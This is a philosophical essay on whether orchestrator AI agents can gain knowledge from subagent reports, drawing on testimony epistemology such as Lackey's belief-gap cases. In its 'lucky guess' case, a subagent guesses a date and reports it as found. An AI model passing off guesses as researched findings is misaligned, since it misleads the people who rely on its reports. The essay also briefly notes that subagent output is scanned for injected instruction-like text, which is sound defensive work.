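# Can a chain of AI agents produce knowledge that none of its members had?

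## Relayed claims and the conditions for knowing them

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies what people can learn from what others tell them. Testimony here means telling someone that something is true, in speech or writing, so that they can believe it on the teller's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* divides the main questions into two groups. One concerns the hearer, and whether she needs evidence that the speaker is reliable before trusting him. The other concerns the speaker, and in particular whether he must know something himself before anyone can come to know it by believing him. Philosophers have argued about this last question for decades without settling it, and Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, still ask whether a speaker's knowledge is necessary or sufficient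 for the hearer's.

The question now also arises in systems where one language model, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to other model instances, called subagents, and combines their reports. The orchestrator comes to believe, or at least writes down, many claims for which its only evidence is a subagent's report.

### What the orchestrator receives

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, Claude's Research feature. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to memory. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits to the task. Each subagent independently searches the web, assesses the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides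 whether to start more subagents. When it has enough information, it passes everything to a separate citation agent, which searches the documents for passages that support the report's claims.

On Anthropic's own test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, both mid-2025 models, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that several agents can use on a problem. Asked for all the board members of the information-technology firms in the S&P 500, a single agent failed after slow, sequential searches, while the multi-agent system split up the job and found the answer.

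According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, a subagent may go through dozens of files, but "only its final message returns to the parent", the orchestrator. Unless the subagent is a "fork", which starts from a copy of the conversation so far, it receives neither the orchestrator's conversation nor the results that the orchestrator's tools returned. It starts with the orchestrator's instructions for the task, its own standing prompt that defines its role, and usually some project instructions and tool definitions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* puts a subagent's exploration at tens of thousands of tokens or more and the summary it returns at often 1,000 to 2,000. A subagent that went through 50,000 tokens and returned 1,500 would pass on text 3% as long as what it went through. The orchestrator may then summarise that summary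 for the user.

The arrangement is designed to leave the evidence behind. A model's recall gets worse as its input grows, so developers keep the search results out of the orchestrator's input. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to the same feature in the company's Codex coding tool, recommends that subagents return summaries "instead of raw intermediate output". In March 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that coding agents widely supported the pattern.

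Developers have added some safeguards, but few of them address whether claims are true. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scans a subagent's final message for text that imitates system instructions but otherwise leaves the wording alone, so false claims get through. The citation agent comes closer because it ties claims to passages, but it starts work only after the lead agent has combined the reports. For outputs such as code or long documents, Anthropic also suggests that subagents save their work to files and give the orchestrator a reference, to limit the "game of telephone". The orchestrator can then read the work itself, but if it doesn't open the file, it still relies on the subagent's account.

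### Knowledge and lucky truth

Knowing something takes more than believing it and being right. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, retell a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A woman reaches into a box of thermometers and happens to pick the only one that works. It correctly reads 98°F. All the others are broken and would read 98°F whatever her temperature. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, since people normally find out their temperature by reading a thermometer. Goldman thinks she still does not know it, because if she had had a fever, she would very likely have drawn a broken thermometer and believed her temperature was 98°F.

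A working account of knowledge therefore requires more than true belief. The believer must have justification, meaning good grounds for the belief. The belief must be safe, meaning that if formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. And there must be no defeater, a reason that takes away the support the belief would otherwise have. The thermometer reader's belief is justified but not safe. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions (Robert Audi, for example, holds that knowledge does not require justification), but together they are enough for the cases that follow.

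Whether her belief was safe depends on what counts as "formed in the same way". It was safe if her way of forming it was reading this particular thermometer, but not if it was reading a thermometer out of this box. There is no generally accepted rule for choosing between the two descriptions, and some philosophers deny that luck of this kind prevents knowledge at all. The same problem arises when an orchestrator relies on a careful subagent but a careless one could as easily have got the assignment.

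The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of defeaters. A doxastic defeater is something the hearer already believes, as when the orchestrator has accepted another subagent's report of the opposite. A normative defeater is something the hearer would believe if she had done her duty as an inquirer, such as that the report contradicts itself two paragraphs down. A factual defeater is a truth, unknown to the hearer, that undoes her support for the claim. The broken thermometers are one example, and the fact that a subagent's source was a parody site would be another.

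### Necessity, chain and sufficiency

A testimonial chain is the sequence of speakers through whom a claim reaches its final hearer. Three principles about such chains organise the dispute.

Under the necessity principle, a hearer can come to know a claim from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. The principle is intuitive, and its defenders have stated it in many ways. Greco reports it in *The Transmission of Knowledge* as the idea that one cannot transmit what one does not have. Graham and Bachman compare a hearer who believes an ignorant speaker to a broke person at a bar whose friend offers to pay the tab but turns out to be broke too.

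The chain principle is weaker, requiring only that someone earlier in the testimonial chain know the claim. Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, separated the two principles by asking whether every speaker must know the claim or at least the first. Michael Dummett, whom Graham and Bachman quote, wrote that the "original purveyor" "must himself have known it". Strictly, the earlier person who knows need not be the first speaker. If one person guesses and the next verifies the guess before passing it on, the second knows the claim and the first did not. In that case, though, the second person is plainly the source of the knowledge.

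The two principles differ when a speaker partway along a chain doesn't know what he passes on. Suppose Ann tells Ben, Ben tells Carla and Carla tells Dev, with each hearer relying entirely on the speaker's word. Under the necessity principle, Dev knows only if Carla does, Carla only if Ben does, and Ben only if Ann does, so if any speaker doesn't know, nobody later in the chain knows either. Under the chain principle, Dev may still know even if Ben doesn't, provided that someone earlier in the chain, such as Ann, knew. The necessity principle entails the chain principle, since the speaker whom the hearer believes is herself someone earlier in the chain, but the chain principle doesn't entail the necessity principle. A hearer who learned something that nobody before her knew would refute both.

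The sufficiency principle says that if the speaker knows a claim and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word, then, barring special obstacles, the hearer comes to know it. Graham, in *Transferring Knowledge*, includes some of the conditions in his statement of the principle: the speaker must be sincere and the hearer justified in accepting what she states. Other obstacles are harder to state as conditions. Jennifer Lackey imagines Pierre, a visitor to Chicago who asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, for directions to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows the way and tells him, but everyone else in that part of town is incompetent or a liar, and Lackey denies that Pierre has learned where the tower is. The case resembles the earlier example of the box of thermometers. In another of Lackey's cases, Jill truthfully reports seeing an orca, but would have said so anyway to attract customers to a whale-watching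 business.

Research agents can put a hearer in a situation like Pierre's. Testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its agents consistently picked content farms, pages built to rank well in search engines, over academic papers and other authoritative sources that ranked lower. The company says that adding advice about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. If one of those early subagents had happened upon a good page and passed on a true claim from it, the orchestrator would have had a knowledgeable source, but largely by luck.

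Graham and Bachman connect the principles. If the speaker's knowledge is sometimes not enough, the hearer needs something more, and in other cases that might be enough without the speaker's knowledge. Necessity would then fail too. This only suggests where to look for such cases, since someone can consistently hold that the speaker's knowledge is necessary but not sufficient.

Two more terms describe how a hearer comes to know something through testimony. In transmission, she gains knowledge that the speaker, or someone earlier in the chain, already had. In generation, she gains knowledge that nobody in the chain had. Greco compares this to the difference between distributing and producing goods in an economy. He uses "generation" more broadly, however, to include anyone who comes to know something for herself, by looking or by reasoning from good evidence. Nobody doubts that a person can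 generate knowledge in that sense, even from other people's reports. Philosophers dispute whether simply taking someone's word for something can ever give a hearer knowledge that nobody in the chain had.

### Four relay cases

Saying that a model knows something assumes that models can have beliefs. This assumption is open to doubt, and it will be dropped in the discussion of whether a subagent's report is testimony at all. If models can have beliefs, a model can believe one claim and not another, as a person can.

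Suppose a user asks for a report on the history of flooding in a small river town, and the orchestrator gives parts of the job to subagents. Four things might happen.

In COPIED CLAIM, a subagent finds a page by a hydrologist who measured the flood of 1953 and wrote that it crested at 4.2 metres. The subagent repeats the sentence without checking it. If the subagent believes the sentence, the sufficiency principle applies at each step, from hydrologist to subagent and from subagent to orchestrator, and the orchestrator knows the height by transmission unless there is an obstacle like Pierre's. If the subagent copies the sentence without believing it, the orchestrator cannot know the height on the subagent's word under the necessity principle, but it still can under the chain principle, because the hydrologist knew.

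In NEW RESULT, a subagent downloads sixty years of daily readings from the river gauge and runs a sound program that counts the days on which the water stood above the town's flood mark. The program returns the correct answer, 212. The people who kept the gauge knew the level on each day, but nobody had ever worked out the count. The subagent reports the figure without checking it or forming any belief about it. This resembles what philosophers call a belief-gap case, in which the speaker has the evidence needed for knowledge but does not hold the belief. If the orchestrator comes to know, on the subagent's word, that the river was above the mark on 212 days, then testimony has generated knowledge, and both the necessity principle and the chain principle are false.

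In JOINED PIECES, one subagent reports that the flood of 1953 destroyed every building on Mill Lane. Another, working separately, reports that the town's only school stood on Mill Lane that year. Each knows what it reports, but only the orchestrator combines the reports and concludes that the flood destroyed the school. The premises satisfy both necessity and the chain principle, but neither applies to the conclusion, because nobody told it to the orchestrator. The knowledge is new to the system, and the orchestrator has generated it in Greco's broad sense, but it is less clear how much of it came through testimony and how much through reasoning. Anthropic's list of board members looks like a simple case of the same kind, since presumably no single subagent held the whole list.

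In LUCKY GUESS, a subagent has to give the year in which the town's flood wall opened. It finds no source and guesses 1961, which is correct. The orchestrator believes the date, and may even be justified if the subagent's other reports have been good. But the belief is unsafe, since the subagent would have given a wrong year just as readily, and no one in the chain knew the right one. Everyone in the dispute can agree that the orchestrator does not know when the wall opened.

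Defenders and opponents of necessity will explain LUCKY GUESS differently. A defender can say that the orchestrator lacks knowledge in both LUCKY GUESS and NEW RESULT because the subagent did not know what it reported. An opponent who thinks that the orchestrator knows the figure of 212 needs another way to distinguish the cases. Safety is the obvious candidate, since the program would have returned a different number if the file had contained different readings. The orchestrator is badly placed to see that difference, because it receives "The wall opened in 1961" and "the river was over the mark on 212 days" as two sentences in a summary. It does not see the failed search behind the first or the program behind the second.

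## Someone in the chain must already know

According to the transmission view, testimony can transmit knowledge but never generate it. Its defenders therefore deny that the orchestrator knows the count in NEW RESULT, just as they deny that it knows the date in LUCKY GUESS. The program in NEW RESULT is sound, so the first denial is hard to accept without strong arguments for the view.

### Whose knowledge counts

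Many defenders of this view require the speaker to know. In passages that Graham and Bachman collect, Michael Welbourne makes it necessary for transmission "that the speaker have knowledge to communicate", and Angus Ross writes that your telling me something can give me knowledge only if you know it. Robert Audi claims only that his testimony cannot give you "testimonially grounded knowledge" of what he does not know himself. You could still learn from his words in another way, for instance by reasoning that people in his position are usually right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Audi also thinks that testimony can generate justification, though not knowledge. A hearer could then have good grounds for a belief when the speaker had none, and still not know it.

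Elizabeth Fricker also holds this view. In *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, Yu (2026) quotes her claim that knowledge gained by trusting testimony is "always and necessarily knowledge at second-hand".

Dummett, by contrast, applied the requirement to the first link in the chain. *On Testimony and Transmission*, by Carter and Nickel, quotes Paul Faulkner's 2011 version, that a hearer has testimonial knowledge "only if a prior speaker knew". Faulkner was answering Lackey's case of a teacher who teaches a theory she doesn't believe. He granted that the teacher does not know the theory, but insisted that someone earlier in the chain does. Carter and Nickel also discuss a stricter wording, under which the first speaker must know the claim "in some non-testimonial way", such as by measuring a flood.

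Sources disagree about Tyler Burge's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists his 1993 paper among those that require the immediate speaker to know the claim, while Carter and Nickel read it as requiring only that someone in the chain know it. Their reading fits better with Burge's 1998 claim that the hearer depends on sufficient justification "in the chain of sources". He later dropped the requirement that any one person in the chain know the claim.

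Moving the requirement back along the chain makes it easier to meet but harder to check. A hearer who wonders whether she is well placed only has to ask about one speaker under the necessity principle, but under the chain principle her position may depend on people she has never heard of.

### Why the hearer would need a knower

The simplest argument is that a speaker cannot pass on knowledge she lacks, just as a broke friend at the bar cannot hand over money. Lackey compares this view to a bucket brigade, in which each person must receive a full bucket before passing it on. Defenders also draw a comparison with memory. Someone who never knew that the bakery was closed cannot know it today simply by remembering, and they argue that a hearer likewise cannot get from a speaker knowledge the speaker never had.

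Lackey disputes the comparison because she thinks that memory can generate knowledge too. Suppose a woman sees the "closed" sign on a bakery door but has good reason to distrust her eyes. A week later she learns that her eyes were fine. She now seems to know, partly from memory, that the bakery was closed, which she did not know when she saw the sign. Both images also assume that speakers pass knowledge to hearers, which the other side denies. A speaker who lacks a belief may still have the evidence for it, and she might pass on that evidence instead.

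In *What is Transmission?*, Greco (2015) responds by claiming less. He treats the speaker's knowledge as a condition on transmission in a special sense, in which being told relieves the hearer of work she would otherwise have to do. A mother who tells her three-year-old that there is milk in the refrigerator transmits knowledge in this sense. A used-car salesman who says that the car has had one owner does not, even if he knows it's true, because the customer still needs evidence that he is honest. Greco thinks defenders of special transmission should not require the speaker's knowledge for all knowledge based on testimony. Limiting the condition this way makes it much harder to refute, but it no longer settles whether testimony can generate knowledge. An orchestrator with good evidence about its subagents might be in the customer's position and learn from them something that nobody knew.

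A stronger argument starts from the hearer's limited evidence. Suppose two subagents each return the sentence "The wall opened in 1961", one because it read the town's records and the other because it guessed. The orchestrator has the same text and the same reasons for trust in both cases. If it knows in only one case, something outside it must account for the difference, and the obvious candidate is that one subagent knew the date. Faulkner argues more generally that testimonial knowledge is knowledge explained by "the epistemic standing of another". Yu connects this to luck. If the speaker knows, the hearer's true belief has a connection to the facts that a lucky guess lacks.

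This supports the chain principle better than the necessity principle, since the explanation can appeal to whoever measured the flood even if an intermediary was ignorant. But it doesn't quite establish either. The subagent that read the records knew the date, had good evidence for it, and would have reported a different year if the records had given one. Any of these might be what matters. Lackey's own explanation is that the speaker's words are reliable. Carter and Nickel point out that Faulkner's reply to her already assumes that a hearer can inherit standing from someone further back, so it will mostly persuade people who already accept this.

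On one version of Faulkner's idea, the hearer inherits the speaker's own evidence. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells you it is true, your belief rests on her proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection to this version. Two detectives each tell you that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, the other has excellent evidence that Seth did, and neither gives you a name. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief, but if you had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict and would not support that belief.

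An orchestrator with matching summaries from two subagents could easily be in this position. But the objection is only to inheriting evidence. If Steph acted alone, the first detective knew that there was one thief, and a defender of either principle can say that his knowledge is enough.

### Does trust rest on a false belief?

Fricker and Faulkner have a further argument, which would secure the necessity principle if it worked. As Graham and Bachman report it, it runs roughly as follows:

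1. To believe something on a speaker's word is, in part, to believe that the speaker knows it.
2. If the speaker does not know it, the hearer therefore has a false belief about the speaker.
3. Nobody knows a thing if her belief in it depends on a false belief.
4. So a hearer who takes the word of a speaker who does not know cannot come to know either.

The third step is a theory of knowledge called "no false lemmas", where a lemma is an intermediate step in reasoning. Graham and Bachman reply that it is no longer a leading account of knowledge, and that people do seem to learn some things by reasoning from a falsehood. For example, a speaker might miscount her audience by one and still rightly conclude that she has brought enough handouts.

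The reply is good, but it answers only part of the argument. The miscount is harmless because about that many people did come, and that truth supports the conclusion just as well. Whether a false belief about a speaker is equally harmless depends on what is true of the speaker instead. In NEW RESULT the orchestrator may wrongly think that the subagent knows the count, but the figure did come from a sound program run on the right readings, and that truth could support the orchestrator's conclusion too. In LUCKY GUESS there is no such truth. So the argument still explains why a guess is not good enough, but everyone already agreed on that case.

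The first step is also questionable, because a three-year-old may believe his mother about the milk without having any view on whether she knows. Developmental research cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that children can recognise other people's thoughts about thoughts from around five or six. An orchestrator, too, might copy a figure from a summary without forming any opinion about what the subagent knows.

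Fricker's later wording is better on this point. In 2015 she wrote that someone who takes a speaker's word is "committed to holding" that the speaker knows, and a person can be committed to something without having thought of it. But then the hearer's knowledge need not depend on a false belief, so the third step no longer applies. The commitment still matters if she finds out that the speaker didn't know. An orchestrator that discovers that a subagent was guessing can't go on taking its word, and must either find another reason for the claim or drop it. It doesn't follow that every hearer whose speaker lacked knowledge was ignorant all along.

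### Reliable speakers who do not know

Most critics of this view would require the speaker to be reliable rather than to know. In *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015), Fricker rejects this "thin" conception, on which any reliable testifier is a good enough source. She argues that to tell someone something is to offer them one's word on it, deliberately and in a shared language. The proper response is to accept that word, which commits the hearer to holding that the speaker was in a position to offer it. Only someone who knows is in that position, so a speaker who is regularly right without knowing should not give her word, and nobody can gain knowledge by taking it.

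Whether a method of forming beliefs is reliable can depend on how the method is described. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker imagines a mechanic who tells her only truths about her car but is wildly wrong about driving directions. She would believe him on any topic, and she happens to ask about the engine. Her method is reliable if we describe it as believing this man about cars. If we describe it as believing whatever people tell her, it is unreliable, as long as she might easily have asked him for directions and believed his answer.

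Fricker prefers the broad description, and concludes from it that a hearer's method is reliable only if she has an effective filter, one that would stop her from believing any false testimony she might easily meet. She thinks people may well have such a filter in everyday life, using what they know about whom to trust and when, even though experimenters have found them poor at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether he is lying. But she doubts that knowledge always requires one. If it did, an orchestrator that could not tell a guessed date from a researched one could fail to gain knowledge from its subagent even when the subagent knew the answer.

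The mechanic case shows that "a reliable speaker" isn't a definite condition until someone specifies what the speaker is reliable about and which other speakers he is grouped with. It doesn't prove that speakers must know. Asking whether the mechanic knows the state of the engine is only slightly clearer, because the thermometer case showed that whether someone knows can depend on the same choice of description.

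The step from proper telling to knowledge is the weakest part of the 2015 argument. Yu separates the necessity principle from similar claims, such as the claim that speakers ought to assert only what they know. Someone can accept that norm and still think that a hearer sometimes learns from a speaker who breaks it. Similarly, antibiotics may cure a patient even if the doctor who prescribed them had lost her licence. Fricker can answer that a speaker's word is a guarantee, and that a guarantee is worthless if nothing backs it. But something other than knowledge, such as a sound program, may back the speaker's word, and she needs to show that only knowledge is enough. Lackey, in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015), replied that the epistemology of testimony should focus on whether speakers are reliable, not on whether they know.

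Fricker's claim covers only what a hearer learns by taking a speaker's word. She and Audi accept that a hearer who has found that a speaker's statements match the facts can treat them as evidence, much as people might predict the weather from how animals behave. In that case it doesn't matter what the speaker knows.

### The four relay cases on this view

The view handles COPIED CLAIM best, because the hydrologist's knowledge satisfies the chain principle even if the subagent knows nothing. Defenders of the necessity principle may also be able to allow for the orchestrator's knowledge.

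Carter and Nickel describe Rupert, a father with laryngitis who gets his eight-year-old son to phone their internet provider. The boy repeats the instructions without understanding them, and Rupert fixes his router. Defenders of necessity can say that the boy works like a voice-message machine and does not testify, and that Rupert takes the word of the person at the call centre, who does know. Perhaps the subagent is a messenger in the same sense. But Rupert knows where the instructions came from, whereas an orchestrator that receives only "the flood crested at 4.2 metres" does not know whose word it would be taking.

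Meeting the chain principle may also not be enough for knowledge if the subagent would have copied a wrong height from a content farm just as readily.

NEW RESULT fails under both principles. Defenders can soften this verdict by letting the orchestrator treat the figure of 212 as a sign, like a gauge reading, since people can clearly learn from an instrument what no one knew before. But the orchestrator would then need its own grounds for thinking the program sound, and the summary contains none.

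If the same subagent had run the same program, got the same output and also believed it, it would presumably have known the count and could have passed that knowledge on. The orchestrator would still have received the same sentence, produced in the same way from the same readings. So on the transmission view, the orchestrator's knowledge depends on a belief in the subagent that makes no difference to anything the orchestrator receives or to the chance that the figure is right. Defenders can accept this consequence in order to hold that knowledge must come from a knower, but it is a serious drawback, and belief-gap cases challenge the view on this point.

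The transmission view is right about LUCKY GUESS, but the belief there is also unsafe, so the case is no reason to prefer that view to its rivals.

JOINED PIECES needs separate treatment because its last step is an inference. Nobody told the orchestrator the conclusion, and in *Testimonial Knowledge* (2016) Graham reports a common assumption that a belief is based on testimony only if someone's testimony to that very claim at least caused or sustained it. Defenders can therefore accept that the conclusion is new.

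They will insist that the orchestrator know both premises. If the second subagent had only guessed the street, the conclusion would be no better than the guess. If the orchestrator knows both premises, it becomes the first to know what happened to the school, and it can pass that knowledge on to the user. The report the user reads may then include a sentence about the height of the flood, which traces back to a hydrologist's knowledge, and one about the school, which traces back to the orchestrator's.

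## A speaker can give knowledge she lacks

Opponents of the necessity principle argue mainly from examples. The principle allows no exceptions, so one good example would refute it. According to Yu, the hearer in such an example must form her belief through testimony, the belief must amount to knowledge, and the speaker must not know what she says. Refuting the chain principle also requires that nobody earlier in the chain knows it.

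### A teacher who rejects the lesson

Lackey's best-known example is Creationist Teacher. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade, believes in creationism and thinks the theory of evolution is false. She admits the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her view rests on faith. She also thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she prepares reliable notes from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her. On the usual view, knowing something requires believing it, so Stella doesn't know what she has told her pupils, but they seem to have learned it.

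It would be awkward to deny that the pupils gain knowledge because, as Yu points out, a pupil's knowledge of biology would then depend on what the teacher privately thought, however accurate the lesson. Even Faulkner, who defends the transmission view, independently devised a similar example and accepted that the pupils could learn from the teacher.

Faulkner replied to Lackey that someone earlier in the chain knows, in this case the biologists whose findings Stella's books report. Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, argues that Lackey's example doesn't show that testimony generates knowledge, although he thinks testimony sometimes does. The knowledge passes from the biologists to the pupils through a teacher who lacks it. Creationist Teacher is therefore a good argument against the necessity principle but not against the chain principle.

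The gap between evidence and belief can also come from grief. In another of Lackey's examples, Distraught Doctor, a doctor understands that all the evidence is against a link between vaccines and autism. Then his daughter is diagnosed with autism shortly after her vaccinations, and in his grief he stops believing what the evidence shows. When a patient asks, he still says there is no link, because he thinks he has a duty to say what the evidence best supports. Here too, other people in the chain know there is no link, so the example has the same limit.

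### Discoveries that the discoverer does not believe

Graham's case Fossil is designed to avoid the reply that the knowledge came from an earlier knower and skipped the speaker. Mr Jones, a creationist, teaches second grade at a school that requires him to teach evolution, so he has studied it until he understands fossils very well. On a field trip he finds a fossil, works out that it comes from a species now extinct, and tells the children that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, partly because he doesn't think the earth is a million years old. Nobody had known about the creature before, so if the children now know, their knowledge can't have come from an earlier knower.

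Burge answers that different people in the chain hold different parts of the knowledge. This would save a version of the chain principle, but not one that requires any single person to know the claim. Carter and Nickel raise a narrower difficulty, that Mr Jones isn't a practising scientist and doesn't follow valid scientific methods. Graham has since described the teacher as having a skill with fossils that parallels a trained scientist's, which partly answers this.

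Carter and Nickel first consider a version with a real researcher, Creationist Post-Doc. Bella, who is also a creationist, finds a hoard of fossils and writes a report showing, by scientific standards, that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She shows it only to Stella, who tells her class. Neither woman believes the claim. But any introductory science book makes the same claim, so someone who thinks the chain must include a knower can point to one of Stella's many other sources. Carter and Nickel call this the overdetermination objection. It doesn't apply to Fossil, because the claim there is about one creature in one place.

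Carter and Nickel's own example, Grant Scholars, combines a professional discovery with a claim that no one else has established. A leading theory in physics predicts a particle that no one has observed, and observing it would be compelling evidence against a certain religious tenet. Three very able physicists hold that tenet. A religious foundation funds all three unconditionally, and each sets up a laboratory expecting to show that the particle doesn't appear. One of them observes it and submits the finding to *Nature*. The journal sends it to the other two as the best-qualified referees, and they repeat the experiment and confirm the result. *Nature* accepts the paper, and Stella, now teaching an optional physics course, tells her class that the particle exists. None of the four believes it. Carter and Nickel suggest in a note that the journal's editor could also share the physicists'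 religion.

The counterexample doesn't depend much on the editor's religion. If the editor does believe the paper, the editor comes to know that the particle exists by taking the word of three physicists who didn't know it, so the chain principle fails one step earlier. A defender of the principle has to say either that the editor doesn't know or that the physicists did.

Carter and Nickel think such examples are easy to construct. The speaker has information that could count as evidence for the claim, and she makes the claim in a setting that suggests expertise, to hearers suited to receive it. She doesn't believe it because her own standards of evidence differ from those normal in that setting. Their second illustration adapts *The Brothers Karamazov*. Dmitri's fiancée hears strong evidence that he killed his father, still can't believe him guilty, and agrees in court that the evidence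 suggests his guilt. A stranger who has just walked in learns from her that it does. This example is weaker than Grant Scholars, because the stranger learns that the evidence suggests guilt, and the fiancée could well believe that and still believe Dmitri innocent.

### Audi's dilemma

Robert Audi argues that none of these teachers gives her pupils purely testimonial knowledge that she lacks. If the pupils rely entirely on the teacher's word, their belief is unsafe, because a teacher like Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that teachers at the school teach only truths, they may well know, but their knowledge doesn't rest on testimony alone.

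Graham replies that the second half of the objection would rule out too much. Pupils whose teachers believe what they teach also have some idea that schools teach truths. If that were enough to stop their knowledge from being testimonial, hardly anything learned in a classroom would count as testimonial knowledge, even though classrooms are a standard example of testimony.

Carter and Nickel reply that Audi's reason for calling Stella unsafe does not apply in Grant Scholars, where her course is optional and nobody requires her to teach the result. But this does not show that she is safe, because she must also choose her material by a good standard, for example by picking results that careful experimenters have confirmed. Graham builds this condition into Fossil, where Mr Jones understands the theory and is committed to teaching it, so he would not easily say that the creature lived there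 if it had not.

Audi also infers too quickly that the teacher's obedience puts her pupils at risk of error. A teacher who would teach anything on the syllabus is likely to teach falsehoods only if the syllabus might easily have contained them. If the school chooses its material carefully, her willingness to follow it makes her more reliable, whatever she privately believes. The pupils' belief can then be safe even if they have never thought about how the school chooses its material.

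### Whether the teacher believes it after all

The belief-gap examples fail if the speakers do believe what they say. Jäger and Shackel report an objection from Christoph Kelp that on some accounts of belief, Stella does believe in evolution. Evidentialist accounts, such as Jonathan Adler's, tie belief closely to evidence that a person has and recognises as sufficient. Stella recognises that the evidence for evolution is overwhelming, so on such an account she believes in it, whatever she says about her faith, and could therefore know it. The objection applies even more strongly to the physicists who confirmed each other's results, since they produced the evidence themselves.

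Lackey doesn't specify Stella's attitude toward evolution, except that it isn't belief. Graham suggests that such a teacher accepts the theory, in the sense of acting as if it were true. Jäger and Shackel doubt this because Stella firmly rejects evolution, and on many accounts a person can accept only what she regards as a real possibility. They add that the answer makes little difference to what the pupils learn.

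Kelp's objection has two drawbacks. On the evidentialist account, Stella presumably holds two beliefs that she can see contradict each other, and the distraught doctor still has a belief that grief seems to have destroyed. The objection also weakens the necessity principle. If recognising sufficient evidence already amounts to believing, then requiring the speaker to believe adds little to requiring that she recognise sufficient evidence. Critics of the principle already suspected that the speaker's evidence mattered more than her belief.

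### A defeated belief and a lie that comes out true

In Lackey's Persistent Believer case, the speaker believes what she says, so Kelp's objection doesn't apply. Millicent has normal eyesight, but a neurosurgeon who is experimenting on her falsely tells her that implants have disrupted her vision. She accepts that her eyes are unreliable but goes on trusting them. As she leaves his office, she sees a badger in Big Bear Field that nobody else sees. Later she tells her friend Bradley about it without mentioning the surgeon, and Bradley, who has good reason to trust her, believes her.

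Millicent's belief is true, and good eyesight produced it. But she has a strong reason to distrust her eyes, and that defeater keeps her from knowing. Bradley has no reason to distrust her eyes. Lackey concludes that he knows there was a badger in the field and that Millicent does not. If Lackey is right, the chain principle fails too, because no one else saw the badger.

Yu considers this the strongest of Lackey's examples. Millicent is sincere and believes what she says, and there is no school or body of experts behind her that could have the knowledge instead. To resist the example, a defender has to hold that her defeater also counts against Bradley, although he doesn't have it. Whether someone knows something would then depend on whether their informant had come across misleading evidence and kept quiet about it.

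Some philosophers accept something close to that. Graham and Bachman retell a case from Gilbert Harman, in which Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates, fearing a coup, have announced on national television that the attempt failed, and everyone except Jill has heard the announcement. Harman holds that Jill doesn't know of the assassination, even though she never came across the false story. Lycan replied that she does know. If Harman is right, evidence a person doesn't have can deprive her of knowledge, and the surgeon's lie might do this to Bradley. But the cases differ, because everyone around Jill has heard the false story, while the surgeon told his only to Millicent.

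Another difficulty is Millicent's habit of ignoring warnings. If her vision really had been damaged, she would still have trusted her eyes and told Bradley falsehoods. How much this matters depends on how easily the damage could have happened. Bradley's belief looks safe if the surgeon invented the story about a healthy patient, but he looks lucky to be right if Millicent has implants that might easily have failed.

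A defender of the transmission view can also require less than knowledge of the speaker. Stephen Wright proposes that she need only have justification for the claim, whether or not she believes it on that basis. Stella, Mr Jones and the three physicists all have such justification. Lackey's Consistent Liar is harder for Wright to accommodate. After a head injury, Bertha lies about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon who can't repair the damage secretly creates a second lesion that makes her consistently mistake one animal for another. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, but lies and says it was a deer. What she says about animals is therefore nearly always true. She tells Henry that she saw a deer nearby, and he believes her. Bertha has a false belief and means to deceive him, but on Lackey's view Henry comes to know there was a deer.

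Yu ranks this example the weakest because Bertha isn't honestly offering Henry her word, so a defender can deny that she is giving testimony in the relevant sense, and because the arrangement is so contrived that Henry seems lucky to end up with the truth. The charge of luck isn't quite fair, because the lucky part was the operation. Since then, Henry would have been right to believe Bertha about nearly any animal she mentioned. The complaint about honesty is better, though it departs from ordinary usage, in which liars tell people things. If the critics are right about Fossil or Persistent Believer, they need Consistent Liar only to show that a speaker can be a source of knowledge without even having good evidence, not to refute either principle.

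### Reliable statements and reliable understanding

Lackey draws from these examples what she calls the statement view of testimony. Hearers learn from what speakers say, so the speaker's statement has to be reliable, but her belief does not. "Unreliable believers can nonetheless be reliable testifiers," she writes. Roughly, a statement is reliable if the speaker would not easily have made it if it were false. Carter and Nickel report that for Lackey the speaker's competence makes her statements reliable. Lackey also requires the hearer to have some positive reasons for believing what people tell her and the surroundings to be suitable, which is meant to exclude cases like Pierre's in Chicago.

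The statement view also explains why a hearer sometimes fails to learn from a speaker who does know. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, Mary sometimes checks whether it is raining by looking out of the window and sometimes by consulting astrological tables. Today she looked, so she knows that it is raining. But a friend she tells by telephone doesn't come to know it. Mary's statement is unreliable despite her knowledge, because she would have said the same thing if she had consulted the tables and they had indicated rain.

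Graham puts the reliability one step later, in the hearer's understanding. On what Graham and Bachman suggest calling the comprehension view, a hearer learns something if she would not easily take a speaker to have said it unless it were true. This condition does not depend on the speaker's state of mind, or even on what she means. In Carter and Nickel's example, wind in the trees that happened to sound like a sentence could give someone knowledge, as long as it would not have sounded that way unless the sentence were true.

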